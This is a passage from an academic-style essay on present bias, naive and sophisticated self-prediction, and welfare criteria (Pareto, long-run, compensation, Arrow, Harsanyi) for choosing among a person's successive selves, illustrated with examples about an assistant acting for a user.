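People's awareness of their present bias was almost unrelated to whether they accepted a contract. When the researchers showed some participants their past attendance and told them that members tend to overestimate how often they will go, demand for the contracts fell, presumably because people who know they may not turn up also know they may lose the $80. The researchers estimate that the contracts left those who took them $8 to $19 worse off on average. *When Commitment Fails* reports a similar outcome from a field experiment in which low-income savers chose their own savings plans and their own penalties for missing payments. Fifty-five per cent defaulted and lost money. Some foresight may therefore be worse than none if it is enough to make people sign up but not enough for them to choose a penalty that will work.

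These results weaken one of the main arguments for assuming sophistication in economic models. Laibson had pointed out that people keep much of their wealth in houses, pensions and other assets that are hard to sell, as though to protect it from their later selves. Tyson replies that people have other reasons to buy a house, and that employers and governments may have designed pension schemes to manage people who would not otherwise save. He blames the habit of assuming sophistication partly on the misuse of Pollak's work as a precedent, and reports another theorist's suspicion that economists favoured the assumption to help their careers, because it fits the orthodox picture of rational choice. Economists would not have corrected this habit by studying savings data. Freeman cites a 2015 result by Blow and colleagues that records of spending and saving cannot be used to distinguish a naive,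 present-biased person from one whose preferences are consistent.

Tyson expects a satisfactory account to combine both assumptions, and doesn't conclude that everyone is naive. The experiments support this view, since most estimates fall between the two extremes, though usually nearer to naivety.

### Tests that need no model of discounting

An estimate of β and $\hat\beta$ is only as good as the β-δ model behind it. Le Yaouanq (2015), in *Anticipating preference reversals*, devised a test that does without the model. Suppose that in the morning Alice would rather eat salad than a burger tonight. She can leave both in the fridge and choose in the evening, or she can let a lottery decide, which gives her salad with probability κ and a burger otherwise. If she expects to choose salad with probability $\hat\lambda$, the two arrangements are equally good to her when

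$$\hat\lambda u(s)+(1-\hat\lambda)u(b)=\kappa^* u(s)+(1-\kappa^*)u(b),$$

where $u(s)$ and $u(b)$ are the morning values of salad and burger. As long as these differ, the equation holds only if $\kappa^*=\hat\lambda$. So the point at which Alice is indifferent reveals her prediction, whatever the two meals are worth to her and however she discounts the future. If she is indifferent at 80 per cent and then eats salad on half of such evenings, she has overestimated herself by 30 percentage points.

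Le Yaouanq's experiment tested memory rather than temptation. Participants could earn a prize on each of ten days by remembering to log in to a website. Beforehand, he found the winning probability at which each participant was indifferent between a lottery and the chance to earn the prize by logging in. He then compared this probability with how often they logged in. He found that 56 per cent were too optimistic, 29 per cent were about right and 15 per cent were too pessimistic. Most of the overly optimistic participants expected some forgetting but underestimated how much.

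Everyone in this experiment wanted the prize throughout, which made the results easy to interpret. Le Yaouanq acknowledges that the test can mislead when people are unsure what they will want. If Alice thinks she might have a good reason to prefer the burger by evening, she will turn down the lottery to keep her options open, and the test may classify her as naive. This seriously limits the test's use for studying changed values, because it takes the morning ranking as the standard and counts every departure from it as a lapse.

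Freeman's alternative is to add an option that a person ends up not using. In the example of the cinema coupon and the four Saturdays, suppose that β is 1/2 and the coupon is valid only for the good film, worth 5, and the Johnny Depp film two weeks later, worth 13. Naive and sophisticated choosers both wait for the Depp film, because half of 13 is more than 5. Now suppose the coupon is also valid for the great film in between, worth 8. The sophisticated chooser foresees that they would give in and see the great film, so they go to the good film instead, acting earlier because of an option they never use.

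If the coupon is valid only for the good film and the great one, both choosers see the good film, since its value of 5 is more than half the great film's 8. Adding the Depp film doesn't change the sophisticated chooser's decision, but the naive chooser now plans to wait for it and ends up using the coupon on the great film. Freeman proves that, under any pattern of discounting, adding an option that goes unused can delay only a naive chooser and hurry only a sophisticated one. His test also avoids asking people to predict their choices, which might change what they do if they like to be consistent.

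### Asking the same question again

All these methods assume that researchers can tell what a person prefers at a given time. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, give reason to doubt this. They showed people pairs of hypothetical patients and asked which patient should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including the years of life they stood to gain, their dependent children, their past drinking and any violent crimes. Each session had 60 pairs. Six of these came up twice in every session, in shuffled form so that participants would not recognise them. The researchers analysed the answers of 404 people who completed three to five sessions, usually about two days apart.

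Participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, and more often when the facts favoured different options. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session. The longer the gap between two sessions, the less the models' predictions for new pairs matched, although the correlation was weak (−0.12).

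This instability made people harder to predict. The researchers compared 153 participants whose answers and fitted models were both relatively unstable with 147 for whom both were relatively stable. AI models trained on one individual's answers had error rates about 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. For a language model trained on everyone's answers, the difference was 5 points. Predictions for the unstable group also tended to get worse as more questions came between the training data and the answer being predicted.

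Some of this variation would occur even if nobody's values changed. If a person with fixed priorities misreads or misjudges 15 per cent of hard cases, they will contradict their usual answer in those cases, and models fitted to 60 such answers will differ between sessions. But random slips would not make the models drift further apart over time, so something else probably contributed to the drift.

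Participants who gave steady answers came to rely on fewer of the eight facts. They may have been getting tired, in which case a system acting for them should give more weight to their early answers. Or they may have been working out what mattered to them, in which case it should give more weight to the later ones. Participants who kept using many of the facts and contradicted themselves might not have settled preferences yet, or they might think that such decisions deserve fresh thought every time. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot distinguish these cases from choices alone and also need to ask people for their reasons. Longer studies would help too, because tiredness passes with rest and a real change of values should not, and because five sessions over a week or two reveal little about how people change over decades.

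### Preferences that nobody can know in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks that people cannot foresee some of their later preferences, however carefully they reflect. In *Transformative Experience* (2014) she discusses experiences that teach people something they could not have learned in any other way. The standard example is Mary, a scientist who has always lived in a black-and-white room. She may know all the physics of colour, but she doesn't know what it is like to see red until she leaves. Paul argues that becoming a parent is like this for some people. To decide whether to adopt a child, they would need to know how much they will value being a parent, and they can't know that until they are one. She concludes that they cannot make the decision rationally in the ordinary way.

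Paul suggests that prospective parents should instead ask how much they value discovering what parenthood is like. Pettigrew objects that this ignores everything about the experience except its novelty, when the experience itself was supposed to matter to the decision. One could avoid the problem equally well by considering only the moral or aesthetic value of having a child.

He prefers to treat the unknown value like any other uncertainty. An applicant who doesn't know whether an adoption agency will accept them can assign a probability to it, and they can do the same for how they will feel about being a parent. Suppose that parents report that 30 per cent of them value the experience at −12, 60 per cent at 3 and 10 per cent at 10, on a scale that the applicant shares. If acceptance is certain, the expected value of applying is

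$$0.3(-12)+0.6(3)+0.1(10)=-0.8.$$

If remaining childless is worth 0 on the same scale, the applicant should not apply. They never needed to imagine parenthood, only to estimate how likely they were to value it to each degree. (Whether two selves can share a scale at all is a separate difficulty.)

Paul objects that a person who decides in this way is alienated from the choice and has let "Big Data" make it for them, much like someone who settles a moral question by doing whatever most people think right. Pettigrew answers that someone who defers to the majority on a moral question learns nothing about their own values, whereas the reports of other parents are evidence about what the applicant's own values will be. Fedyk's results give this reply some practical support. If people recognise others' failings but exempt themselves, imagining their own future may be a worse guide than looking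 at what happened to other people.

Sarah Moss, another philosopher, objects that such probabilities don't amount to knowledge, and that rational decisions require knowledge. About 0.7 per cent of living people die in a given year, but you don't thereby know that a particular man of 35 has a 0.7 per cent chance of dying, because the rate for men of his age may be quite different. Likewise, parents who resemble the applicant may be happier or unhappier than parents in general. This is a good reason to look for closer matches, but it seems a weaker reason to call the decision irrational, since any group can be narrowed further, and people who buy life insurance also have to rely on a group that could be narrowed.

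### Listing a person's future selves

Anyone choosing for a person's later selves must first predict what those selves will want. The experiments suggest that people asked to make this prediction will expect their later preferences to be too much like their present ones. Telling people about the error corrects only part of it. At the gym, those who received the warning and their own attendance records lowered their $\hat\beta$ from 0.86 to 0.78, when the true β was about 0.55. Alice's assistant would probably learn more from what she ate after her last few resolutions than from how sincerely she makes the next one. It also should not take a request to be bound as proof that she has foreseen what she will want.

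The assistant also needs a standard for deciding when a new self has appeared. Counting every changed answer would be too loose a standard, because the kidney study's participants changed their answers within a single session. It would be safer to wait until a change has lasted for some time and Alice can give a reason for it.

Even a good forecast of a person's later preferences will be a set of possible selves, each with a probability. Aneri, who is wondering whether to join the police, could ask serving officers how their values changed. She might conclude that she has a 70 per cent chance of coming to care much more about conformity and a 30 per cent chance of staying as she is. She would then have to apply a rule for combining her selves to both possibilities and weight each result by its probability. Forecasting this way works best for common changes, such as taking up a profession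 or having children, because many people have been through them and can report what they came to value.

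## Pareto comparisons among a person's selves

Once Alice's assistant has a list of her selves and knows what each of them wants, it needs a rule for choosing between options that they rank differently. The least controversial rule relies only on unanimity. Moving from $y$ to $x$ is a Pareto improvement across selves if

$$u_t(x)\ge u_t(y)\ \text{ for every } t,\quad\text{with } u_t(x)>u_t(y)\ \text{for at least one } t.$$

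Nobody has to weigh one self's gain against another's loss, so it doesn't matter that the selves' utilities have no common scale. The rule does assume that the same selves exist whichever option wins. (Testing a choice against selves who may never exist is a different matter, and comes up later in connection with AI systems that change people.)

In the example of the report due on one of four Saturdays, the cost of missing the film is 3, 5, 8 or 13, depending on the Saturday, and β is 1/2. The table gives the cost of each date to each self, assuming that selves ignore past costs. The reward is the same for every date, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

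| Report written on | Self 1 | Self 2 | Self 3 | Self 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st Saturday | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2nd Saturday | 2.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3rd Saturday | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 4th Saturday | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 13 |

All four selves prefer the second Saturday, when the sophisticated chooser writes the report, to the fourth, when the naive chooser writes it. The first Saturday is also a Pareto improvement on the third and the fourth. But the Pareto criterion does not rank the first against the second, because self 1 prefers the second, while self 2 would rather find the report already written.

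The same three rankings hold in this example if the selves count past costs in part or in full, but in other problems the assumption about past costs matters a good deal. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that the Pareto principle always needs some assumption about how people value their own histories, and economists have little evidence for choosing one.

### The long-run criterion

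O'Donoghue and Rabin think the natural standard in most situations is what a fully informed person would now wish their whole course of behaviour to be. In the β-δ model, this means dropping β. For a hypothetical self 0, who exists before the first Saturday and has nothing to decide, every date lies in the future, so β cancels out. This criterion ranks every pair of dates. The long-run costs are 3, 5, 8 and 13, so the first Saturday is best.

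The long-run criterion turns out to be a weighted sum of the selves' own utilities. Let δ be 1 and let selves ignore the past, so that self $t$ has utility $u_t=v_t+\beta\sum_{\tau>t}v_\tau$. Long-run utility is $L=\sum_\tau v_\tau$. To write $L$ as $\sum_t w_tu_t$, notice that the satisfaction of period $\tau$ enters self $\tau$'s utility in full and each earlier self's utility at β. The weights must therefore satisfy

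$$w_\tau+\beta\sum_{t<\tau}w_t=1\quad\text{for every }\tau .$$

The first equation gives $w_1=1$. Subtracting each equation from the next gives $w_{\tau+1}=(1-\beta)w_\tau$, and so

$$L=\sum_{t=1}^{T}(1-\beta)^{t-1}u_t .$$

When β is 1/2, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The weighted costs add up to 2.5 + 2.5 = 5 for the second Saturday and 6.5 + 3.25 + 1.625 + 1.625 = 13 for the fourth.

As long as β is below 1, every weight is positive, so every Pareto improvement, meaning a change that helps some selves and hurts none, raises $L$. But a change can raise $L$ without being a Pareto improvement. Moving the report from the second Saturday to the first cuts the long-run cost from 5 to 3 but makes self 1 worse off. With δ below 1, the weights become $(\delta(1-\beta))^{t-1}$ and the argument is the same. If δ is 1 and the selves also give past satisfaction some weight γ below 1, each weight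 is $(1-\beta)/(1-\gamma)$ times the one before it, so the long-run utility of someone who discounts the past exactly as much as the future counts all their selves equally.

Kang (2015), in *Welfare criteria for quasi-hyperbolic time preferences*, states the connection differently, saying that efficiency by the Pareto criterion implies efficiency by the long-run criterion. This is true of changes, which seems to be the intended meaning, but false of outcomes. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no available change would be a Pareto improvement. The second Saturday is Pareto efficient, yet the first is better by the long-run criterion. For outcomes, long-run efficiency implies Pareto efficiency, because an outcome that maximises a sum with positive weights cannot be Pareto improved. Kang and Wang (2019), in *Pareto criterion and long-term perspective criterion under myopic discounting*, extend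 the result to other forms of discounting and take it as an extra argument for Pareto-improving policies, since these also raise long-run utility.

A related theorem in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto* (2018) concerns a planner who discounts exponentially on behalf of many generations, never overrules a preference they all share, and ignores nobody. If the horizon is long enough, this planner must in general be more patient than the most patient individual is in the long run. A person's selves can take the place of the generations. In the β-δ model, a planner who discounted the future faster than δ would in effect give some distant selves negative weight, and might reject a change that every self wanted.

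None of this settles whether to drop β, but one reason to do so is that present bias may be a mistake. Rasmusen (2012), in *Internalities and Paternalism*, quotes an example from Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel in which American visitors to London keep getting hurt because they look left before stepping into the road. Observers would attribute this to error rather than to a strong preference for looking left.

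But a low β can also come from a coherent concern for one's future. In *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, Strulovici and Galperti (2011) argue that a forward-looking person should care about their overall well-being in every later period, which includes how each later self feels about what is still to come. They show that such a person must be time-inconsistent. Suppose each self counts the next self's overall well-being at 1/2, the following one's at 1/4, then 1/8 and so on. Satisfaction one period away gets a weight of 1/2. Satisfaction two periods away gets 1/4 directly and another 1/4 through the next self, who also cares about it, for a total of 1/2. The total is 1/2 at every future distance, just as when β is 1/2 and δ is 1. The person with the report may have preferences like these, in which case the long-run criterion would override a considered view about the future.

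### Plans that are worse for every self

Sophisticated choosers often make plans that fail a Pareto test, even though they foresee their later selves' choices. For example, the person discussed earlier, with logarithmic utility and 120 to spend over three periods, ends up spending 60, 40 and 20, but all three selves would prefer 55, 40 and 25. The first self gains $\ln\frac{55}{60}+\frac12\ln\frac{25}{20}$, or about 0.02, and the other two gain from the extra 5 in the last period.

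The first self could leave 65 instead of 60, but the second self would then spend two thirds of it, about 43, and pass on only 22. Given that split, the first self would rather not save more. The second self would do better if it could promise in advance to spend only 40, but it can't, because the first self decides before the second exists.

The cinema coupon is a starker case. The sophisticated chooser spends it on the mediocre film, although every self would prefer the Johnny Depp film three weeks later. Even self 3, who would be tempted to spend an unused coupon on the great film, gets 6.5 from the prospect of the Depp film and nothing if the coupon has already been spent. The naive chooser, who sees the great film, also does better than the sophisticated one by the Pareto test.

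In both examples, somebody able to bind all the selves could make them better off. In *Commitment and Welfare*, Caliendo and Findley (2014) ask when the plan that self 0 would choose does this. In their main example, a tree bears one fruit each period. Its owner can eat the fruit at once, when it is worth 1/2, or let it ripen for one period, when it is worth 1. After that it rots. With β = 0.4 and δ = 1, every self values a ripe fruit next period at 0.4 and an unripe one now at 0.5, so in equilibrium they always eat unripe fruit. Self 0 would like them always to wait.

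If only two selves follow self 0, the first of them objects, since it gets 0.5 by eating at once and 0.4 by waiting. With three selves after self 0, the first gets 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 from self 0's plan and 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 in equilibrium, so it agrees to the plan, as do the other two. As more selves are added, self 1 is always the last to agree, because it has to give up a fruit without inheriting a ripe one. If the unripe fruit is worth 3/4, unanimity requires six selves. If the fruit is worth 1/2 but β is only 0.1, unanimity requires eleven. If the tree lives forever, all the selves prefer self 0's plan however low β is.

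Surprisingly, adding more selves with conflicting wishes makes agreement easier. Caliendo and Findley explain that each self then controls a smaller share of what happens. Self 0's plan differs from self 1's ideal in only the first two periods, whereas the equilibrium differs from it in every period except the first. So as the number of periods grows, the equilibrium gets steadily worse for self 1 relative to self 0's plan.

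Caliendo and Findley find the same pattern for spending. With logarithmic utility, β at 1/2 and four periods, the sophisticated chooser divides 120 into 48, 36, 24 and 12, but every self would prefer 30 in each period, provided that none of them gives much weight to the past. If the selves value past spending as highly as present spending, it takes eight periods for all of them to prefer an even split, because with only four the second self prefers having spent 48 in the first period. Across the values of β and γ they tried, the number of selves needed ranged from four to nine.

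If each self cares only about its own period, the selves never all prefer self 0's plan, because any change makes at least one of them worse off. Caliendo and Findley also leave out naive choosers, because it is hard to say how well off a self is when it looks forward to a future it won't get. Borissov finds another plan that improves on the sophisticated one, in which each self adopts the saving rate it would want every later self to follow too. At least in the standard growth models he examines, the person then saves more than a sophisticated chooser and every self is better off.

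### When one lapse ends the rule

Sometimes the selves can escape a bad equilibrium without anyone binding them. Suppose the fruit tree never dies, β is still 0.4 and δ is 0.9. If each self expects all later selves to eat unripe fruit whatever happens, it eats unripe fruit too, because 0.5 is more than 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The title of a LessWrong post, *Agents can get stuck in self-distrusting equilibria*, describes this kind of trap.

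Suppose each self expects its successors to wait for ripe fruit as long as nobody has ever lapsed, and to stop waiting permanently after the first lapse. Eating today's fruit gains the present self 0.14 but loses it future ripe fruit that it values at 1.44, so each self waits. Both patterns are intrapersonal equilibria for the same preferences, and every self is better off in the second.

The threat in this example looks rather empty. A lapse leaves the tree exactly as it was, and the selves could simply agree to start again. Dong (2025), in *Addiction and Bright-line Rules*, has a model in which a lapse does leave something behind. Past use of a drug builds up a stock $s$, which decays over time and grows with each new dose $a$:

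$$s_{t+1}=\rho s_t+a_t,\qquad 0<\rho<1 .$$

A larger stock makes the person worse off and the next dose more attractive. Each self bases its decision only on the stock it inherits. Some equilibria contain what Dong calls a bright line. Use stays low below this line, but a self that goes even slightly above it sets off a climb to permanently heavy use.

Dong proves that if the person is patient enough about the long run, every equilibrium without a bright line leads to heavy use. Each self expects its successors to indulge anyway and sees little point in holding back. If past use also strengthens the craving enough, each of these equilibria has a counterpart with a bright line that is a Pareto improvement for starting stocks of past use from the line (or just below it) upwards. The benefits go to people who start at or near the line. Above it, the two equilibria prescribe the same behaviour,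 so the rule doesn't help someone whose past use is already heavy. If the line is at complete abstinence, no starting stock reverses the comparison.

In this model, a brief craving is enough to make a person break a moderate limit, because at any bright line above zero they must be indifferent between keeping to it and bingeing. If they strictly preferred to keep to it, a self that inherited a slightly higher stock would return to the line instead of relapsing, and the threat of relapse would no longer be credible. Abstinence is more robust because a later self cannot completely undo the effects of a first dose, so the person can strictly prefer to abstain and can withstand a small shock. Dong suggests that this may explain why more than 90 per cent of American addiction programmes insist on abstinence.

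A bright line may be better than none and still not be good. If a person is patient enough, some equilibria keep use *below* the moderate level that someone without present bias would choose, and Dong gives anorexia as an example of a rule that has become a compulsion. The best bright line is also hard to pick, because a lower one may suit every self when the stock starts low but not when it starts high.

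### Comparing plans at the point of decision

Dong compares the selves at the same date under the two equilibria, even though by then they have consumed different amounts and may be in quite different health. Asheim (2008), in *Procrastination, partial naivete, and behavioral welfare analysis*, thinks comparisons across different histories make little sense. He considers a task that lowers utility by 1 when done and raises it by 5 a period later, with β = 1/2 and δ = 4/5, and asks whether each self would prefer the person to do it in period 1 or period 2.

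Self 0 prefers doing the work in period 1, by 1.2 to 0.96, and self 1 prefers period 2, by 1.2 to 1. Selves 2 and 3 have no decision to make about the timing, and each wants to be the one who collects the payment of 5. Self 2 therefore prefers period 1, which also spares it the work, and self 3 prefers period 2. These two would disagree in the same way if the person had no present bias.

Asheim therefore compares plans at every point where the person might face a decision, including points they never reach. One plan dominates another if following it from each of these points onwards leaves the self deciding there at least as well off, and leaves at least one of those selves better off. He judges plans by what the person will actually do rather than what they naively expect to do. For people with consistent preferences, the test reduces to the ordinary one.

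Asheim's test still favours the sophisticated report-writer in the four-Saturday example. If the report is unwritten on the first Saturday, that day's self loses 2.5 under the sophisticated plan and 6.5 under the naive one. On the second Saturday the losses are 5 and 6.5, and after that the plans coincide. But the test doesn't rank the two plans for the coupon. If the coupon is still unused on the second Saturday, the sophisticated plan is worth 5 to that day's self and the naive plan only 4. The Depp film also loses its advantage, because a self holding the coupon on the third Saturday would rather see the great film.

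No plan can dominate the sophisticated chooser's plan, in Asheim's sense, when the problem has a last decision and no self is ever indifferent. To do at least as well for the last self, a rival plan would have to include that self's best choice, which the sophisticated plan also includes. The rival then has to match the sophisticated plan's choice at the decision before that, and so on back to the start. So the test cannot detect the loss to the person who spends 60, 40 and 20, even though that loss was the main reason for worrying about sophisticated plans.

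The Pareto comparison counts against naivety even when there is no last date. If the person can do Asheim's task in any period, a sophisticated chooser does it with probability 1/2 each time, which is worth 1 to every self that hasn't yet done it. Someone who thinks they are at least 50% likely to keep their present preferences puts the task off every time and gets nothing.

Asheim's test also favours offering people a way to bind themselves to do the task next period, which raises the 1 to 1.2. The self who then has to do the work would rather wait, but Asheim holds that this regret is irrelevant as long as all the selves up to the moment of commitment agreed. This seems too convenient, because binding a self then also excludes its objection, and Alice's assistant could use the same reasoning to justify locking the freezer in a great many cases.

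### Whether later selves could pay

Economists comparing policies that affect different people often don't require unanimity. A change passes Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks's compensation test if those who gain could compensate those who lose and still come out ahead, even if no payment takes place. Rasmusen applies this test to the successive selves of one person.

His example has three selves with the same income and no way to borrow. The middle one, self 1, can smoke, which gives it 1 unit of utility and later lowers self 2's utility by α. Suppose that α is 1.5, money earns no interest, a pound is worth one unit of utility, and self 1 gives self 2's utility half weight (β = 0.5). Smoking is then worth 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 to self 1. A ban would hurt self 1, so it is not a Pareto improvement. But self 2 would pay up to £1.50 for the ban, and self 1 would accept £0.50, since each pound taken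 from self 2 is worth only a net 0.5 to self 1. The ban therefore passes the compensation test, and in this model it does so whenever α is greater than one plus the interest rate. This condition doesn't depend on β, so a ban can pass the test even for someone with no present bias.

In practice, an earlier self can pay a later one by saving, but a later self can pay an earlier one only if someone will lend against the later self's income. If the person cannot borrow, self 2 has no way to transfer its money back. If the person can borrow freely, an impatient self 0 will already have spent everything, leaving self 2 with nothing to offer. If self 1 is patient enough to be saving, money from self 2 is no inducement, since self 1 is already choosing to pass money to self 2. Rasmusen points out the irony that self 1 then refuses to help self 2 because it cares about self 2 so much. In the last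 two cases, the test supports a ban only if the person is present-biased and self 0 provides the payment.

The result also depends on which self starts with the right to decide whether self 1 smokes. With borrowing, self 2 may be too poor to buy a ban from self 1. But if self 2 had started with that right, self 1 would have been too poor to buy it, and the ban would have stood.

Rasmusen doubts that hypothetical payments can justify much. If Smith has a dog and would prefer Jones's cat, and Jones would prefer the dog, swapping makes both happier. But if Smith gives Jones the dog and doesn't get the cat, both are worse off, because the dog fights the cat and Smith has no pet. Rasmusen describes a proposal by the economists Jay Bhattacharya and Darius Lakdawalla that involves real payments. A person could buy a licence that subjects their later self to high cigarette taxes but also gives that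 self a lump sum large enough to leave it better off overall. This can work because the money goes from the earlier self to the later one.

### Selves who no longer exist

Without compensation, the Pareto criterion doesn't resolve most serious conflicts between selves, because it never ranks two options if one self strictly prefers the first and another strictly prefers the second. O'Donoghue and Rabin can describe most of their welfare comparisons as roughly Pareto comparisons because the selves they consider all want the same films and differ only over timing. Even then, the criterion ranks just three of the six possible pairs of dates for the report. When it does reject an outcome, it may not select a replacement. The selves who spend 60, 40 and 20 would all prefer either 55, 40 and 25 or 52, 42 and 26, but the first self prefers the first of these alternatives and the other two prefer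 the second.

Gul and Pesendorfer have a more basic objection to the usual practice of judging a person's choices by the preferences of the earliest self. They say it has a planner "forever guarding the perceived interests of the nonexistent former selves" (quoted in Caliendo and Findley). The Pareto criterion doesn't put the first self in charge, but it gives every former self a veto, so the objection applies to it too. Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2023) observe in *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics* that it remains an open question in this branch of economics which self should have authority.

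Caliendo and Findley reply that with enough selves, self 0's plan doesn't sacrifice any self to a former one. If all the selves could step outside time and choose between that plan and the equilibrium, they would all choose the plan. This is a good answer when the equilibrium is the only alternative. It helps less once the plan is under way, because a self may then want to keep the benefits of its predecessors' restraint without exercising any itself.

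Suppose someone has bound themselves to save the coupon for the Depp film, but on the third Saturday wants to be released to see the great film. Selves 1 and 2 no longer exist, but even if we ignore them, the release is not a Pareto improvement, because self 4 would lose a film worth 13. With present bias, a restraint that a past self imposed usually protects a future self, so an adviser can defend it without appealing to past selves.

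Another defence of the earliest self is that people judge a choice better before it becomes immediate. Rasmusen finds this plausible for someone deciding a year ahead whether to take up smoking, but much less plausible for someone who commits tonight to climbing Everest without oxygen next year in order to boast about it at a party.

Neither defence covers a lasting change of values. If Alice comes to prefer good food to good health and never changes back, her later selves may all want the assistant to drop her old instructions, and only her former self objects. Dropping them is a Pareto improvement if her former self is left out, but if that self is counted, the Pareto criterion can't rank dropping the instructions against keeping them. The criterion gives no reason to count her former self or to leave it out.

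## Weighted averages of the selves' utilities

In one of Pettigrew's examples, Fernando must make an irrevocable choice about whether to have a tenth of his pension sent to effective charities during his retirement. He would like to opt in, but he knows that by the time he retires he will want the money to go to his children. Because his present and retired selves disagree, neither option is a Pareto improvement on the other. A rule that ranks every pair of options must sometimes favor one self's preferences over another's, so it needs a way to determine whose.

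### What rankings leave out

Fernando could let his selves vote. A vote can't resolve a disagreement between two selves, and it can also fail with three. Suppose someone choosing where to live will rank the options differently at different ages.

| Age | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | City | Coast | Farm |
| 50 | Coast | Farm | City |
| 70 | Farm | City | Coast |

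Two of the three selves prefer the city to the coast, two prefer the coast to the farm, and two prefer the farm to the city, so majority voting produces a cycle.

The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern in 1785, and in 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) lists the conditions he placed on any procedure for turning individual rankings into a collective one. Applied to selves, they are:

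- The procedure works for any rankings the selves might have.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If every self strictly prefers one option to another, the combined ranking puts that option higher (weak Pareto).
- No single self's strict preferences prevail whatever the others want (no dictator).
- The combined order of two options depends only on how the selves rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

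With at least three options, no procedure meets all of these conditions.

Pettigrew would keep the ban on dictators. If only Aneri's present self had a say, she could never join the police for the sake of the values she would later hold, however well the job would suit them. He is willing to drop independence, which the Borda count violates. It gives an option more points the higher each self ranks it, so the order of two options can depend on how many others lie between them. Selves don't submit ballots, so the usual complaint about this method, that voters can misreport their rankings to help their favourite, mostly doesn't apply.

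But the number of options ranked between two others is only a rough sign of how strongly a self prefers one to the other. Pettigrew compares two groups of three, each of which could equally be one person's selves. The first group scores option *a* at 10, 4 and 7 and option *b* at 1, 5 and 3. The second scores *a* at 5, 1 and 6 and *b* at 4, 10 and 4. In both groups the first and third members prefer *a* and the second prefers *b*, so a procedure that uses only rankings must treat the groups alike. Yet *a* has the higher average in the first group (7 to 3) and *b* in the second (6 to 4).

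Arrow left out strength of preference because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Amartya Sen later extended Arrow's framework to include it. Weighted averages require the selves' utilities to share a scale, which is itself a difficulty.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi found a set of conditions under which a weighted sum is the only possibility. His theorem concerns preferences over lotteries, meaning options whose outcomes have known probabilities, and it has three premises. Each individual's preferences satisfy the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, so that some utility function $u_i$ ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The preferences of the observer who chooses for the group satisfy the same axioms. And whenever all the individuals are indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer. Mongin (1994)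 gives the conclusion as

$$u=\sum_i a_iu_i+b .$$

If the observer also approves of every Pareto improvement, the weights $a_i$ can all be positive.

By the third premise, the observer's utility for a lottery can depend only on the individuals' expected utilities. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each individual's expected utility is halfway between their utilities for the two lotteries, and by the second premise so is the observer's. With other odds, each of these utilities is an average weighted by the odds. The only functions of the individuals' utilities that preserve averages in this way are weighted sums, possibly with a constant added.

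The version of Harsanyi's theorem that Pivato condenses in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem* applies to any collection of individuals with preferences over the same lotteries. The individuals need not be different people, so Fernando's two selves could be such a collection. Some of the theorem's premises are doubtful, though.

The second premise rules out a preference for fairness in how one decides. Suppose one option is worth 1 to the first self and 0 to the second, and another is worth 0 to the first and 1 to the second. Tossing a coin would give each self a chance of getting its preferred option, but no weighted sum can rank the toss above both options. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, trace this kind of objection to a 1967 paper by Peter Diamond. The objection has force for people, who may resent never having had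 a chance, but it seems weaker for selves, unless a retired man can reasonably complain that his younger self didn't toss a coin.

Sen objected to Harsanyi's claim that the theorem establishes utilitarianism. Von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities represent choices among gambles, and a further argument is needed to show that they measure how well off anyone is. A cautious self and a bold one could get equal satisfaction from every outcome and still have differently shaped utility functions. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), Sen considered Harsanyi's theorems hardly relevant to social ethics. Pettigrew's view that utilities describe something real in a person's mind would help to connect utilities with well-being, but it is an extra assumption.

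Mongin and Pivato emphasise a different weakness, which is that the theorem requires everyone to use the same probabilities. The result generally does not hold when individuals' probabilities differ. The probabilities of successive selves are bound to differ, because they learn and forget things.

### Averaging utilities but not beliefs

Pettigrew also recommends a weighted average, but he first asks what to average. A person's preferences between options depend on how they evaluate each one, and those evaluations depend on what they believe and value. One could combine the selves' preferences, their evaluations, or their beliefs and their values separately. Preferences only rank the options, which leaves out too much, so the choice is between the other two.

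They can give opposite answers. In one of Pettigrew's cases, Isaak and Jeremy are choosing between two restaurants, Silvio's and Thai Garden, but don't know which of two pairs of menus the restaurants are serving tonight.

| | Probability of first menus | Silvio's, first menus | Silvio's, second menus | Thai Garden, first menus | Thai Garden, second menus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaak | 0.1 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
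| Jeremy | 0.9 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1.5 |

Isaak's expected utility is 2.1 for Silvio's and 1.9 for Thai Garden. Jeremy's expected utilities are 3.7 and 2.9, respectively. Both prefer Silvio's, so any weighted average of their expected utilities ranks it first. But averaging their beliefs and utilities separately, then calculating expected utilities from those averages, gives 2.5 for Silvio's and 4 for Thai Garden.

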